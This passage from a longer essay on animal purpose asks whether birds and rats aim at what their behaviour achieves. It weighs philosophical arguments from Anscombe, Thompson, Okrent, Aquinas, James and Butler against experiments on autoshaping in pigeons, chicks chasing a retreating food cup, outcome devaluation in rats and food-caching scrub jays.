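Suppose instead that "in order to" means the same thing throughout. If both premises are about function, the conclusion is only that digestion is one of the functions of pecking, which Okasha's reasoning already allowed. Even functions don't always form chains. The shrub bears fruit in order that birds will eat it, and birds eat fruit in order to nourish themselves, but the shrub doesn't bear fruit in order to nourish birds. Fruit that didn't nourish birds would serve the shrub equally well, as long as they kept eating it and carrying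 its seeds. The chain breaks because it moves from what benefits the shrub to what benefits the bird, whereas pecking and digesting both benefit the thrush.

If both premises are about aims, the argument is more interesting but still not quite valid. Suppose a woman drives into town to buy a cake for her son's birthday. In the shop she hears that her neighbour has lost his job, and she buys the cake to cheer him up instead. She drove into town in order to buy a cake, and she bought the cake in order to cheer up her neighbour, but she did not drive into town in order to cheer him up. A chain of aims holds only if the agent already has the further aim when taking the earlier step, and takes that step because of it. To apply the chain to the thrush, we would already have to know that it aims to digest when it pecks, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

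An orderly series of steps doesn't always need an aim that covers the whole series. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James quotes the German writer G. H. Schneider's analysis of how hamsters hoard corn. In Schneider's account, a hamster feels an urge to strip a full ear of corn when it sees one, to hurry home once its cheek pouches are full, and to empty them when it sees its store. Schneider may have been wrong about hamsters, but his account is coherent, and in it the animal builds up a winter store without ever aiming to have one. A bird could likewise peck when it sees a berry and swallow when it feels one in its bill, and its gut could then digest the berry without the bird ever aiming to digest it.

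### Is digestion part of what "eating" means?

A more philosophical argument starts from the meaning of "eat". A hole does not eat a stone that falls into it, and a sword swallower does not eat the sword. Perhaps taking something in counts as eating only because of its role in nourishment. If so, a creature that aims to eat seems to aim at something nutritive, even if it knows nothing about digestion.

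Anscombe held a view of this kind about the word "eating". Thompson quotes her as saying that eating is "intrinsically a nutritive act", and that we would rely on this to recognise eating in an animal built very differently from us. She thought eating was a nutritive act even when a particular meal failed to nourish, just as copulation is generative though many copulations produce no offspring, and an acorn is the seed of an oak whether or not an oak grows from it. Calling something an acorn depends on how oaks reproduce as well as on the object itself.

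Thompson develops this with an imaginary descendant of the shark that lives on plankton, which it filters from the water through structures on its sides. Sometimes it also chases, chews and swallows smaller fish, as ordinary sharks do. But none of the flesh reaches its bloodstream. It turns into a foul brew, which the creature occasionally spews out to frighten predators. A diver might say the creature was eating the fish, but Thompson thinks this would be wrong. Nothing the diver could see at the time would reveal the mistake, because whether swallowing is eating depends on the part it plays in the life of that kind of creature.

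He makes a similar point about cell division. When an amoeba's chromosomes double and separate, the amoeba is reproducing, but when the same thing happens in a human cell, it is part of growth or repair. Looking more closely at the cell won't show which it is, because the difference lies in how amoebas and humans live.

If Thompson is right, his example counts against the claim that the thrush aims at digesting. An ordinary shark and its imaginary descendant could follow the same scent, turn when the fish turned and stop once they had swallowed it. The same things might steer both animals, yet one would be eating and the other preparing a weapon. So both could have the same aim, to swallow the fish. The difference in what happens to the flesh afterwards belongs to our description of the two kinds of life.

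Thompson might resist this separation. He thinks any description of an organism *as* an organism already depends on its form of life, and "it is after the fish" is such a description. He even says that if lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce an exact physical duplicate of him, the duplicate would have no ears, brain or blood, and wouldn't be alive, because it would belong to no form of life. Many readers will find that hard to believe. But even if we can't describe an animal's aims without relying on what we know about its kind, the things we rely on need not all be part of the aim.

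Thompson takes a comparison with baseball from the philosopher John Rawls. A runner can steal a base only because the rules of baseball exist. Without them he would just be running from one spot to another. Describing him as stealing second base therefore relies on the rules, but he isn't running so that baseball will have rules. The runner at least knows the rules, whereas a thrush presumably knows nothing about nutrition. We can truly say that the thrush is trying to eat the berry, provided we remember that "eat" is our word and includes more than the bird needs to be aiming at. "It is trying to get the berry and swallow it" attributes less to the bird and explains the pecking equally well.

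### Ends that keep an animal alive

The argument from survival is harder to dismiss, because it includes an account of where aims come from. The philosopher Mark Okrent draws on Aristotle to defend such an account in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*.

Okrent begins by asking how a lion differs from an iron bar. Both respond to their surroundings, and the bar is in some ways more reliable, since it always rusts in water vapour while a lion doesn't always crouch when a buffalo is near. Okrent argues that we say only the lion perceives because its responses serve a goal, making it more likely that the buffalo will end up in its stomach. Catching buffalo matters because lions that don't eat the right food die and so can't keep hunting. From this he concludes that nothing can act for an end unless it mostly gets what it needs to stay alive. On his view, an animal must have natural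 ends to have desires, but not the other way round.

A defender of the inference could build on this, since swallowing food keeps a thrush alive only if the bird digests it. If the bird has aims only because its activities sustain its life, then digestion seems a better candidate for its aim than swallowing.

The weak step is inferring what an animal's aims are from what makes it possible for the animal to have aims. Paper money works only if people generally accept it, but a shopper who hands over a banknote is trying to get bread, not to keep the currency in use. Okrent doesn't make this mistake. He says that the content of a desire matches the particular goal the animal is acting to reach, which can be very specific. If a piece of meat contains poison, a lion wants it as meat, not as poison.

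Okrent also gives a reason for attributing desires that applies to the lion's hunting but not to its digestion. A healthy heart always acts in order to pump blood, but a healthy lion only sometimes acts in order to catch a buffalo, even when one is nearby. Something in the lion must differ between the times it hunts and the times it doesn't, and this difference is the desire. How it hunts then depends on what it perceives, such as whether the buffalo is upwind. The gut is much more like the heart than like the hunting lion. It works on whatever food reaches it, and although hormones and nerves adjust the process, we can explain why digestion has started without mentioning what the lion wants or sees.

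Okrent's general condition is also open to doubt. A chick that hatches during a famine and starves within days never gets what it needs, but it would be odd to deny that it was ever seeking food. Okrent could say that the condition concerns how such animals fare over time, or as a kind. That would save the condition but tie it even less closely to what one bird is seeking at one moment.

Aristotle seems at first to support the inference. In the second book of the *Physics*, he says that swallows make nests and spiders make webs for the sake of something, although they neither inquire nor deliberate. He adds that plants grow leaves to shelter their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. He thinks it absurd to deny a purpose merely because we don't see anything deliberating, since a skilled craftsman doesn't deliberate either.

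So Aristotle would agree that thrushes eat for the sake of nourishment. But he would say the same about roots, and nobody concludes that a root is trying to get nourishment in the way that a thrush is trying to get a berry. He answers the objection that birds can't have aims because they don't think things through, but he doesn't show that an animal aims at whatever its activity is for. As Okrent explains, Aristotle thought that a developing foetus has an end, though nobody designed its development, and that among natural events only the actions of certain animals call for an explanation that mentions how the animal represents things.

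Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, drew this distinction more explicitly. In question 1 of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that everything acts for an end, but that creatures without reason tend towards theirs as an arrow flies towards the target an archer has aimed it at. In question 6 he asks whether animals do anything voluntarily, and answers that they do in a limited sense, because they have imperfect knowledge of their ends. Perfect knowledge includes understanding that a thing is an end and how an action leads to it. Animals perceive only the thing itself, and move towards it at once without deliberating.

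This description of imperfect knowledge fits a thrush going for a berry it sees, but not digestion, which the bird cannot see or taste. The defender's best reply draws on another part of the *Summa*, where Aquinas says animals have a natural power to sense what is useful or harmful. A bird gathers straw, he says, because straw is useful for building a nest, not because it pleases the senses. Perhaps the thrush likewise senses that the berry is nourishing.

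A bird can respond to useful things without knowing what they are useful for. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, asks whether birds building their first nest have any idea what will happen in it. Such birds have never had chicks, yet they choose moss and grass carefully and weave them skilfully. If moss can look right to a bird that has no idea of eggs, a berry can look right to a thrush that has no idea of nourishment.

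### What a hungry animal wants

James thought most talk about the purposes of instincts makes this mistake. People say that an animal has an instinct of self-preservation, or a love of life, and so picture it obeying abstractions that it has almost certainly never formed. According to James, a cat chases a mouse and runs from a dog because it is built that way, without any notion of life or death.

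To make this easier to accept, James asked readers to think about their own dinner. Hardly anyone thinks about the usefulness of food while eating. A person "eats because the food tastes good and makes him want more", James wrote, and would probably laugh if you asked why he should want more of something that tastes like that. Science may find that human habits are useful, but people don't follow them for that reason. James thought animals feel the same way about their instincts, so a nest full of eggs seems to a broody hen to be simply the thing to sit on.

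The example shows that a creature can eat purposefully without aiming at what eating is for, even if it knows what that is. James exaggerated when he said that not one man in a billion thinks of utility at dinner, since athletes and people with diabetes do. But they have an aim that most diners lack, so they read labels, weigh portions and eat things they don't like.

However, James treated instinctive acts as reflexes, "as fatal as sneezing". If the thrush's peck were only a reflex, the thrush might not aim at the berry either, since nobody sneezes with the aim of clearing the nose. An opponent of the inference who relies on James therefore has to accept his point about utility without accepting that the peck is a mere reflex.

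James limited his claim to animals that have not yet seen the results of what they do. An insect that never sees her eggs hatch must lay them without foreseeing that they will. A hen that has already raised a brood probably expects chicks when she sits on her second clutch, and a rat that once escaped from a trap may ignore the bait next time. But an animal can foresee only the results it has noticed. An experienced thrush could come to expect berries to relieve its hunger, or a certain kind to make it sick. It could hardly come to expect enzymes to break down the pulp, because it has never noticed this happening.

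More than a century and a half before James, the English bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler argued that hunger is directed at food itself. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he attacks the view that people do everything out of self-love by distinguishing a person's general desire for happiness from particular appetites, each for some external thing. Having that thing is the appetite's end, whether or not it is good for us on the whole. On this view, a hungry person wants the bread. She may also want to be healthy, but she can have either desire without the other.

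Butler also argued against the idea that what we really want is the pleasure of eating. People enjoy eating food more than they would enjoy swallowing a stone because they already have an appetite for food. If the pleasure depends on the appetite, he reasoned, then the appetite must have been for something other than the pleasure. This is less conclusive than it looks, since a child's first chocolate may please her because of an appetite for sweet things, but she can then want the next one for the pleasure. Even so, the argument explains how an animal could want food without first forming an idea of any future benefit or enjoyment.

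The stone is an awkward example for birds, because many seed-eating birds swallow small stones, which stay in the gizzard and help to grind up the seeds. This is as clear a case as any of a bird doing something in order to digest its food, in the sense that digestion is the function of the behaviour. But a pigeon picking up grit may only be after small hard bits of a certain size. In Butler's terms, its appetite can rest in the grit, even though the grit is of no use to it except in digestion.

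### Results that people foresee but don't intend

James's diner may not think about digestion at all, but even someone who knows exactly what eating will do to him need not be aiming at it. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, imagines a man who eats the sixth and last slice of a pizza even though he has had bad indigestion since the third, already feels as if his stomach will explode, and knows that another slice will make things worse.

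McAdam uses the case to make a point about desires that go wrong, but the case also illustrates the difference between what a person foresees and what he intends. The man knows that eating the slice will cause him pain, and he eats it intentionally, but he doesn't eat it in order to be in pain. He would gladly take a pill to prevent the indigestion, and he wouldn't feel that the pill had spoiled his plan, though losing the slice would spoil it.

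We can ask the same about digestion. Someone recovering from a long illness may eat in order to put on weight. If her doctor told her that her body was absorbing nothing, she would think her meals had failed and would try a different food or treatment. Digestion, or something close to it, is part of her aim. A man chewing sugar-free gum knows he will get almost no nourishment from it, and he doesn't regard this as a failure. Most diners are somewhere in between. They expect to digest their dinner and would be alarmed to learn that they couldn't, but the alarm could come from a standing wish to be healthy, which need not be why they are eating.

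Some results are so closely tied to what a person does that it sounds absurd to say he didn't intend them. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They blow him up with dynamite, then say they didn't intend to kill him, only to blow him to pieces. A defender of the inference could say that eating and digesting are just as closely tied, so nobody can intend one without the other.

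But eating and digesting are easier to separate than being blown to pieces and dying. Digestion takes hours, illness can prevent it, and a person can vomit soon after a meal. The dinner guest who says "I only wanted to taste it" is believable. The thrush probably doesn't foresee digestion at all. If a man can be certain that digestion will follow his eating and still not aim at it, the mere fact that it regularly follows can't make it a bird's aim.

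### What an animal does and what goes on in it

Another difference is that eating is something the thrush does, while digestion happens inside it. This is easy to miss because "the thrush eats" and "the thrush digests" have the same grammatical form, which makes it seem that the bird does both.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking with a spider whose legs a child is moving with strings. The legs might move in the same way, but only the first spider is moving them. Steward, who discusses the example, points out that we can see this difference without knowing whether spiders have beliefs or intentions. It seems to be the same as the difference between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm someone else lifts.

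Frankfurt argues in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that an agent guides the movements that belong to its actions. He saw that guidance alone doesn't make a movement an action, because some bodily processes guide themselves. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, and a mechanism in the eye controls how far. The movement has a purpose, but it isn't an action, because the mechanism, not the person, guides it. The same is true of the muscle movements that push food along the gut. Tyler Burge, whose account covers much simpler creatures, also ties agency to what the whole animal does.

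In a human meal, the boundary between eating and digesting is in the throat. A person can chew faster, stop chewing or spit the food out, but once it passes the back of the mouth, reflexes take over. A thrush can likewise turn a berry round in its bill or drop one that is too big, but after swallowing it, the bird can do little to control what its gut does with it.

McAdam called the difficulty of drawing this boundary in theory the digestion problem. Many philosophers think an action is a bodily movement that a mental state, such as a desire, causes in the right way. McAdam asked why, on this view, we should say that the animal moves itself rather than that a part of it moves the rest. His first answer was that some parts have the function of producing movements that help the whole animal live as it should. When such a part performs that function, the movement belongs to the animal. But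 a healthy digestive system also produces such movements, so his answer implied that we are as active in digesting our lunch as we are in walking across a room.

McAdam first tried to solve the problem by limiting his account to behaviour, meaning the observable movements an animal makes in its characteristic activities, usually in response to what it perceives. Gut contractions aren't behaviour in this sense. This gives the right result, but mainly by leaving digestion out, and McAdam admits that he has no full definition of behaviour. Being behaviour also isn't enough to make something self-movement. His example is a wasp that goes through a fixed routine without fully controlling it.

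His other solution is that desires represent something and the gut doesn't. A desire for food represents something in the world that is good for the animal, and can lead the animal to act differently in different situations. When the man eats his sixth slice, his stomach digests it efficiently, although he would be better off if it didn't. McAdam concludes that desire can track what is good for the whole animal and that digestion can't.

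This contrast is a little too sharp. A stomach that throws up rotten meat also responds to what is good for the animal, even if it represents nothing. But McAdam's account of desire is relevant to the thrush even if the contrast is imperfect. He stresses that an animal can pursue its good without any idea of "the good". It needs only basic desires for things such as food, drink and safety. The thrush desires food, not digestion, though digestion is one reason the desire is useful to it.

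Steward draws the boundary differently. On one view she sets out, we credit a movement to a creature, and not to events in its parts, only if the creature can settle something about what happens. A cow can't decide never to graze, but it can take one path or another across a field. This view depends on a disputed claim about freedom, that the cow could have moved differently even if everything beforehand had been the same. She also observes, more modestly, that people do many things without intending them, such as scratching an itch absent-mindedly. So a movement can be the animal's own without having any aim.

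An animal can also aim at something that isn't one of its actions. A person who takes a sleeping pill aims to fall asleep, although falling asleep is not an action. The recovering patient aims at something her gut will do. So even though digestion merely goes on in the thrush, the thrush might still aim at it. To do so, it would have to do something else that brings digestion about, as the patient does.

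To have the aim of digesting, the thrush would need some way of telling how digestion was going, or at least some idea of what was supposed to happen, and this would have to affect its pecking. The patient changes her diet when she sees on the scales that she isn't gaining weight. A thrush can't weigh itself, but it may feel full, regain its energy or become ill after a bad berry. Feeding experiments can test whether such effects change what a bird or a dog will eat.

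## Pigeons, rats and jays: testing what an animal is after

In the late 1960s psychologists found that pigeons kept pecking at a lit disc even when every peck lost them grain. This seems to count against the idea that a hungry bird pecks in order to get food, which few people would deny, whatever they think about digestion.

The pigeons were in a small box with a feeder. Above the feeder was a disc, called a key, that could light up. Pigeons readily learn to peck a key if pecking brings grain. Psychologists treated this as a model case of *operant* behaviour, which an animal produces because of what the behaviour has brought it before. In *Pavlovian* conditioning, an animal comes to respond to a signal because something important follows it. A dog, for example, comes to salivate at a tone that precedes food, even though salivating does not bring the food.

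### Pigeons that peck their food away

In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck* (1968), Brown and Jenkins lit a key briefly and then delivered grain whatever the pigeon did. The birds began to peck the key anyway. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked it within 160 trials, most first doing so between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons did not reliably peck if the light came after the food, or if light and food came at unrelated times.

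Perhaps the birds were superstitious. If a pigeon happens to peck just before the grain arrives, it may peck again, like a gambler who keeps wearing the hat he had on when he won. This can't explain a bird's first peck, because no grain has yet followed a peck, but it might explain the later ones.

Williams and Williams ruled this out in 1969 with *omission training*, in which a response cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. They lit the key for six seconds and then delivered grain, unless the pigeon pecked the key, which turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Ten birds had this rule from the start, and according to Lewon and Domjan, all ten began pecking and nine persisted. Other birds, which had first earned grain by pecking, pecked slightly less when the rule changed but continued over more than 1,000 trials.

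Sheffield had devised the procedure for dogs, cancelling their food whenever they salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials. Nobody supposes that she was salivating in order to get food, and the pigeon's peck seems to be much more like her salivation than anyone had expected. When a pigeon didn't peck, grain still followed the light, and this pairing was enough to keep the birds pecking. So "the pigeon pecks the key in order to get grain" is false here if it means the bird pecks because pecking gets it grain.

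The sentence may still be true as a claim about function. Outside the laboratory, the look of food is usually part of the food, as a berry's red skin is part of the berry, so a bird that pecks at whatever has come to signal food will usually get something to eat. Williams and Williams created a situation in which this tendency deprives the bird of food.

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams tested whether pigeons were sensitive to the rule that a peck cancels the grain. They gave the same birds two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain, and when it was white, pecking had no effect on the grain. They matched how often grain came on the two kinds of trial, so that any difference in pecking would have to come from the rule. They found that the birds were sensitive to the rule, even though it did not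 stop them pecking.

One reason may be that pigeons have more than one kind of peck. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams measured how long each peck lasted. Birds' first pecks at a key were short, whatever the procedure. Rewarding or not rewarding these short pecks did little to change how often they occurred, but long pecks did depend on their consequences. The researchers proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding, while long pecks are controlled by their consequences. If so, two pecks that look much the same to a casual observer may happen for different reasons.

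Pigeons also differ from one another. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that some birds learned to hold back and so got more grain. Birds that couldn't hold back shifted their pecks to a second, harmless key when they had one. A later study by Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had. Its procedure was slightly different, since the key stayed lit after a peck, but Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds may have differed too.

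They support this with a computer model that combines two ways of learning. One tracks what leads to what, and so can predict that pecking the key loses the grain. The other only attaches value to features of the surroundings, such as the key or the feeder, and draws the bird towards those that have gained value. A simulated pigeon that relies mainly on the first waits by the feeder, and one that relies mainly on the second keeps pecking. The model reproduces both sets of results, but Lesaint and colleagues set its parameters by hand and aimed only for a qualitative match. It shows only that a mixture of birds could explain the disagreement.

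Omission training may be a problem for Marcus's claim that an animal can't act against an aim it still has. The pigeon presumably wants the grain and is somewhat sensitive to the rule, yet it pecks anyway. Marcus could reply that a bird can be sensitive to the rule without believing that pecking loses the grain. But if the model is roughly right, part of the bird may be organised around getting the grain while another part pulls it towards the key, and it is then unclear which we should call the bird's own aim.

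### Eating the signal

If pigeons don't peck the key as a means to grain, the form of the peck may help show what they are doing. In 1973 Jenkins and Moore tested pigeons that were both hungry and thirsty throughout, using one signal for food and another for water. Most of the birds made movements like eating at the food signal and like drinking at the water signal, a difference that a change in their needs can't explain. Rats do something similar. They lick and gnaw a lever that slides into the cage just before food arrives, but mostly sniff and paw one that comes before pleasurable stimulation of the brain.

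A pigeon might have learned these movements from a lifetime of pecking grain and dipping its beak in water. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this by making sure that no chick had such experience with its own reward. They fed newly hatched chicks by hand in the dark, and the chicks that would get food as their reward never pecked at food. The chicks that would get water were later given a dish of dry mash to peck at, but still got all their water by hand. Each chick then saw a lit key for six seconds, after which the experimenter put mash, water or sand into its beak. If the chick touched the key, the delivery was cancelled.

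The four chicks in the food group first touched the key after 11 to 21 pairings. Of the 140 touches that the observers recorded while the food signal was lit, 137 were quick pecks with the beak open, as when a chick eats. In the water group, 142 of 147 were slow movements like those chicks make when drinking, with the beak scooping or nibbling at the key. None of the chicks that got sand approached the key that signalled it. Putting food or water into a chick's beak made it swallow and fidget a little, but didn't produce the pecking or drinking movements.

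So the chicks in the food group could not have learned that pecking gets food, because they had never got food that way, and those in the water group had never got water by dipping their beaks in it. Woodruff and Starr concluded that chicks hatch with whole patterns of feeding and drinking, and that a signal paired with food or water in the mouth can release them. The signal directs a pattern that belongs to eating to a particular place, but this doesn't show that the chick is trying to eat the key. Whether the chick is after anything in the key, as a thrush might be after a berry, would depend on whether it did something different when it found nothing there.

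### Chicks that chase their food away

The key was only a signal for food. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested chicks with food itself, in a cup they had already learned to eat from. He put 40 hungry young cockerels, one at a time, into a long, straight alley. Light sensors tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction.

For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moved 20 centimetres away, leaving the chick 10 centimetres further from it. To reach the food, the chick had to walk away from it, which closed the gap by one centimetre for every centimetre walked. For the other half, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so a chick could reach it by walking towards it but had to walk twice the usual distance. In each half, only the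 cup moved for ten chicks, while for the other ten the walls they could see moved with it.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| The cup and the visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

These figures cover ten days with ten trials a day, and a trial counted as successful if the chick reached the cup within a minute. Five of the ten chicks in the hardest condition never got beyond the nearest starting point, less than eight centimetres from the cup. When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, chicks in all four groups reached the stationary cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the earlier failures were not due to weak legs or poor appetite.

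He took this to support a theory in which animals act to bring about certain perceptions. On this view, the chick selects what should loom larger, here the cup, and its legs then automatically do whatever normally makes that happen. When the cup retreats slowly, the chick keeps walking and reaches it. When the cup retreats twice as fast as the chick advances, the same mechanism widens the gap, and the chick runs harder. Approaching the cup was a behavioural goal for these chicks, since they reached it despite an unfamiliar disturbance, but they could cope with only a limited range of disturbances.

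The unsuccessful chicks may still have been after the food. A man who tries to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror keeps pushing the pencil the wrong way, but he is clearly trying to trace the star. The chicks ran after the food, but not because running got them food. At least at first, they were not sensitive to the fact that walking towards the cup drove it away.

Some chicks later did a little better when only the cup moved. They learned to walk to glittering tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. With practice, though, they began to turn towards the cup too soon, which drove it away again. Hershberger describes them walking slowly away from the cup, pecking at the wall "with pretended interest", and then turning suddenly to lunge at it. He may have been reading too much into their behaviour. The chicks may only have been wavering between the tape and the food,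 which is how he himself explained why they got worse.

One chick in the hardest condition, No. 3, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways with its head up, apparently watching the tape above the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was straight in front of it. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. It had to avoid looking at the food in order to get it, and evolution could hardly have prepared it for that method. Its movements look more like a means to an end than the other chicks' running does, although Hershberger thought it had only learned a fixed pattern of steps.

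### Making the reward unwanted

To find out whether an animal acts because of what its action brings, experimenters can make the result unwanted and then see whether the animal still acts. Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson used it with rats in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, summarise the procedure:

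1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The rats ate the pellets and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several rounds of this, they ate fewer pellets. For a comparison group, the pellets and the illness came at separate times.
3. The rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer brought any pellets.

The rats that had pellets paired with illness pressed less than the comparison group. Both groups had been ill, so general malaise wouldn't explain the difference.

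The last step had to be run without pellets. If pellets had still come, a rat might have pressed, tasted something it now disliked, and pressed less next time, which would show only that a nasty result discourages an action. Since no pellets came, a rat that pressed less had to combine two things it had learned at different times, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad. An animal that had merely acquired an urge to press at the sight of the lever would have pressed as before.

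In a later experiment with sugar solution as the reward, Balleine and colleagues also ran a test in which the rats still received the solution. Rats that had been ill after drinking it at first responded about as much as the comparison group, then quickly slowed down. Someone who looked only at the session total might have concluded that these rats knew in advance that they didn't want the sugar.

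The results support "the rat presses the lever in order to get pellets" far better than the pigeon experiments support the corresponding sentence about the key, because the rats pressed less once they no longer wanted the pellets. The test can also show how specific an animal's aim is. If an experimenter put an animal off one of two foods and it stopped working for that one only, "it was after food" would be too general. Rescorla did roughly this in the 1990s with rats that pulled a chain for one reward and pressed a lever for another. After he paired one reward with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it.

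### Having to taste it again

Balleine and Dickinson found in experiments from the early 1990s that a rat that has been ill after drinking sugar solution doesn't always stop working for it at once. They let thirsty rats press a lever for the solution in a single session and then made them ill. Some of the rats tasted the solution again before being tested with the lever, and only those rats pressed less.

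Balleine and Dickinson thought that illness changes how the sugar tastes to the rat, but that the rat has to taste it again to find out. They call this *incentive learning*. A person who gets food poisoning from prawns may likewise order them again a month later, and discover only at the first mouthful that she can't bear them. If the illness had simply taught the rats that sugar predicts sickness, they should not have needed a second taste.

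Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. These rats pressed as much as hungry ones unless they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. A full rat doesn't seem to know automatically that it won't much want a pellet.

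Rescorla's rats seem to be an exception, since they had no chance to taste the spoiled food again. Balleine and colleagues think this depends on how close an action is to the reward. In the experiments where rats needed a second taste, they pressed a lever and then pushed a panel to reach the food. Without it, illness made them push the panel less but did not reduce their lever pressing. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so the lever and the chain were the last things the rats operated before eating.

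They tested this in 2005 by training 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for a drink, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats had learned the order, since they were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, but not the reverse. After a session with sugar solution, half of the rats had an injection that made them ill straight away, and the others had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without reward, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were ill after the sugar, and those that tasted it again performed the first action less than those that didn't, but the second action just as often.

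Balleine and colleagues suggest that an action close to the food depends partly on Pavlovian learning, as the pigeon's peck does, while an action further from the food depends on what the animal has found the result to be worth. This makes it hard to learn a bird's aim by watching it peck, because pecking is almost always the last thing a bird does before it eats. If a thrush fell ill after eating berries and stopped pecking at them, the sight of berries might merely have stopped prompting it to peck. There would be better evidence about its aim if it also stopped doing something further from the meal, such as flying across the garden to the shrub.

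### When actions become habits

An action that began with an aim may lose it. After long training, rats often press a lever as much for a spoiled reward as for a good one, sometimes even when they have tasted the reward again and could have learned that they don't like it. Psychologists say that the pressing has become a *habit*. The lever now prompts the rat to press, regardless of what pressing brings. Similarly, a woman who has gone off sugar may still put a spoonful in her tea when she is thinking about something else.

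Habits also seem to form more readily when a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. When every press has the same chance of producing food, pressing faster brings more of it, and rats stay sensitive to the food's value for longer.

Psychologists don't agree about how general the change is. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Dickinson and colleagues' own experiments on hunger gave mixed results. Tasting the pellets while not hungry made less difference to rats with longer training, but the effect reappeared in the last study, when they let the rats taste more. Some supposed habits may therefore be actions whose results the animal has not had enough chance to re-evaluate.

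So we can't say once and for all whether rats press levers in order to get food, because the same press by the same rat in the same box might have an aim in the rat's first week and none two months later. Failing a devaluation test also doesn't show that an animal can't have aims, since the woman with the sugar has plenty.

### Dickinson's two criteria

Dickinson generalised from such experiments to two criteria, set out by Okasha, for when an action is goal-directed in the full psychological sense. First, whether the animal acts must depend on whether it wants the result at the time, which outcome devaluation tests. Second, the action must be sensitive to the causal connection between the action and the reward, which Dickinson calls the instrumental criterion. If food that used to follow one action begins to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this and switch.

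Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. The pigeons' short key pecks seem to fail the second, as does the running of most of the chicks whose cup retreated too fast. Both kinds of bird carried on even though their actions kept them from getting the food. Those experiments don't show whether the birds met the first criterion, because nobody spoiled the food to see whether they would stop.

Okasha thinks the second criterion is too strict, as Allen and Bekoff and the philosopher Peter Carruthers had argued before him. He accepts that a creature probably must be capable of some learning to have states like beliefs and desires. But learning about cause and effect is needed for a particular kind of reasoning, of the form "if I did this, I would get that". An animal could want something, perceive where it is, and act on both without reasoning in this way.

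To apply the second criterion to Ristau's plovers, an experimenter would have to arrange for an intruder to go *towards* the young whenever the parent feigned a broken wing, and see whether the parent gave up the display. If the parent kept displaying, we might conclude that plovers can't learn a new rule about intruders, and still think that this plover had been trying to lead this intruder away. This is why Anscombe's conditions for stalking, that the cat has the bird in view and does the appropriate thing on catching it, are weaker than Dickinson's.

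Okasha would instead count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits that this test is vaguer, and says that applying it usually takes experiments. People are also poor judges of which explanations are feasible, as the case of the *Portia* spider showed, whereas with Dickinson's criteria an experimenter knows exactly what to change. Behaviour that looks purposeful, such as a pigeon's pecking at a key, has repeatedly failed those criteria.

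The two sides may be answering slightly different questions. A chick lunging at a cup seems to have an aim even when it fails to reach the food. To do one thing *in order to* bring about another, an animal must also do the first at least partly because it leads to the second. Dickinson's second criterion is a reasonable test of that, but it is too strict as a test of whether the animal has any aim at all.

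### Food for tomorrow

A rat in these experiments gets its pellet soon after it presses, but jays store food and come back for it much later, so they are a good test of how distant an animal's aim can be. Okasha describes work by Clayton, Emery and Dickinson on scrub jays, which put off storing food while other birds are watching and choose places that the others can't see. Clayton and colleagues argue that only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this. But a bird might hide food out of sight without any thought of eating it later, just as Schneider's hamster supposedly filled its store one urge at a time.

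To show that a jay stores food *for later*, experimenters have to separate what it wants now from what it will want when it recovers the food. In 2007, Correia and colleagues gave western scrub jays their fill of one food, then let them store both that food and a second one. Jays normally store less of a food they have just had enough of. But some of the birds were given their fill of the second food just before they recovered their stores, so they now wanted the first. After some experience of this, these birds began to store the first food even though they were tired of it at the time.

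In the same year, Raby and colleagues let jays spend their mornings in one of two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. One evening, the birds unexpectedly had nuts to store and access to both rooms. They stored more nuts in the room where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment, each room offered a different breakfast, and the jays tended to store each food in the room that didn't offer it.

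Both results fit the idea that the jays were providing for a later meal, but other explanations fit them too. In the first experiment, the birds changed what they stored only after they had recovered stored food, so finding a food when they wanted it may have rewarded them for storing it. In the second, the jays may have associated one room with hunger, and hunger with storing. Or they may generally tend to store food where they have found little of it, which would spread their supplies sensibly even if they weren't thinking about the future.

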